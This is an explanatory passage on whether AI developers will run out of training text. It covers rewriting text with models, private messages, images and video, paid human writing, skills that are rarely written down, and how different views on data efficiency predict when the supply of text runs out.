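Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is less clear how much of this text would help train another model. Repeated training on models' output, without any human text, can make later output more uniform and less realistic. Generated text has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the answers.

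Rewriting existing text can also help a model learn more from it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a model on 5 billion tokens of educational web text, then used it to rewrite those pages as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations, or questions and answers. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. At every size they tested, up to 3 billion parameters, the mixture beat the best result from the original text alone. For the largest model, repeating only the originals made the loss worse after three passes.

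The new models also did better than the models that had written their text, so a rewriter's ability does not limit how good a model trained on its text can be. Rewriting takes considerable extra compute but is still practical. When the two models are the same size, producing a rewritten token takes two-thirds as much compute as training on it.

In a separate experiment with plentiful text, Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewrites for general web text rose with compute to 32% and then levelled off. At that share, the same human text would yield about 1.5 times as much training text, which would delay a shortage by less than seven months if demand doubles every year. The best share for mathematics and code reached 100%, but the outside model that wrote those pages had trained on better mathematics and code than the originals contained, so some of the benefit came from additional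 human data rather than from rewriting.

#### Private text, pictures and paid writing

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using this text in addition to the public web would delay the exhaustion of training data by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, competing companies control the data, and much of it is probably low quality.

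Estimates of the stock of images and video depend on how many text tokens each image is taken to equal. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 30 tokens for each image or second of video, midway on a logarithmic scale between estimates of three and several hundred. This gives about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, which they considered too little to change their conclusion. The following year, *AI in 2030* suggested that such data might increase the stock tenfold or more. A tenfold increase would add 3.3 years at g = 2, but only if a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text. The BabyLM entries trained with pictures have so far provided little evidence of this.

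Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which they consider too expensive for general training, although paid writing can be worthwhile for particular skills.

#### Skills that few people have written about

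In the formula, all text is interchangeable. Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity (more of the same kind of data), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of skills missing from the data). Whether efficiency gains can outpace demand for text is a question of quantity. A company might have trillions of spare tokens but no record of how an analyst builds a financial model step by step, because the web mostly contains finished spreadsheets.

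For such a skill, demand does not need to grow for there to be a shortage. If the available record is k times too small for current methods, and nobody adds to it, the time until models can learn the skill is:

t = ln k ÷ ln e

A record a thousand times too small would be enough after 10 years at e = 2, after 17 years at e = 1.5, and after about 61 years at e = 1.12. Slow progress hardly matters for general text, and it therefore matters even less for rare skills, where collecting more examples would usually be quicker. A single thousandfold improvement would make the record sufficient immediately. Neither gradual progress nor a single large gain helps with Reed's case of a skill that has no record at all.

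### What each view predicts

People who think models lack a learning method expect e to stay low until someone finds that method, and then expect one very large gain. They disagree about when someone will find it, but it may be after the text runs out. At e = 1.12 and g = 2, developers would use up the text in about 2029, while Patel's range for human-level continual learning begins at the end of 2030. In the meantime, developers would depend even more on expert examples and practice environments.

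Those who attribute the gap to an unequal comparison dispute how large a gain is available. If saving text takes a great deal of compute, as the LessWrong essay's author expects, g and e are not independent, because that compute can't be used to train on more text. The most likely result is a series of moderate gains, each postponing the exhaustion of text by a few years. This view also gives more reason to hope that video and practice in simulated worlds will add to the stock of training data.

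Forethought, which expects the gap to close, disputes the assumption that e will stay near its past rate. If automated research tripled the pace of improvement in data efficiency, the yearly gain would rise from 1.12 to about 1.4, and at g = 2 the stock would last 6.5 years instead of four. To keep the stock from ever running out, data efficiency would have to improve at about six times its past pace. The past rate is very uncertain, so the required speed-up could be much smaller or larger.

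Forethought also accepts that shortages in the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the benefit of larger pretraining runs, and could significantly delay the automation of AI research. That is when faster progress in data efficiency would be most useful. Reed disagrees about the stock of data itself. He thinks the date when developers run out of web pages matters much less than how quickly companies can record people at work.
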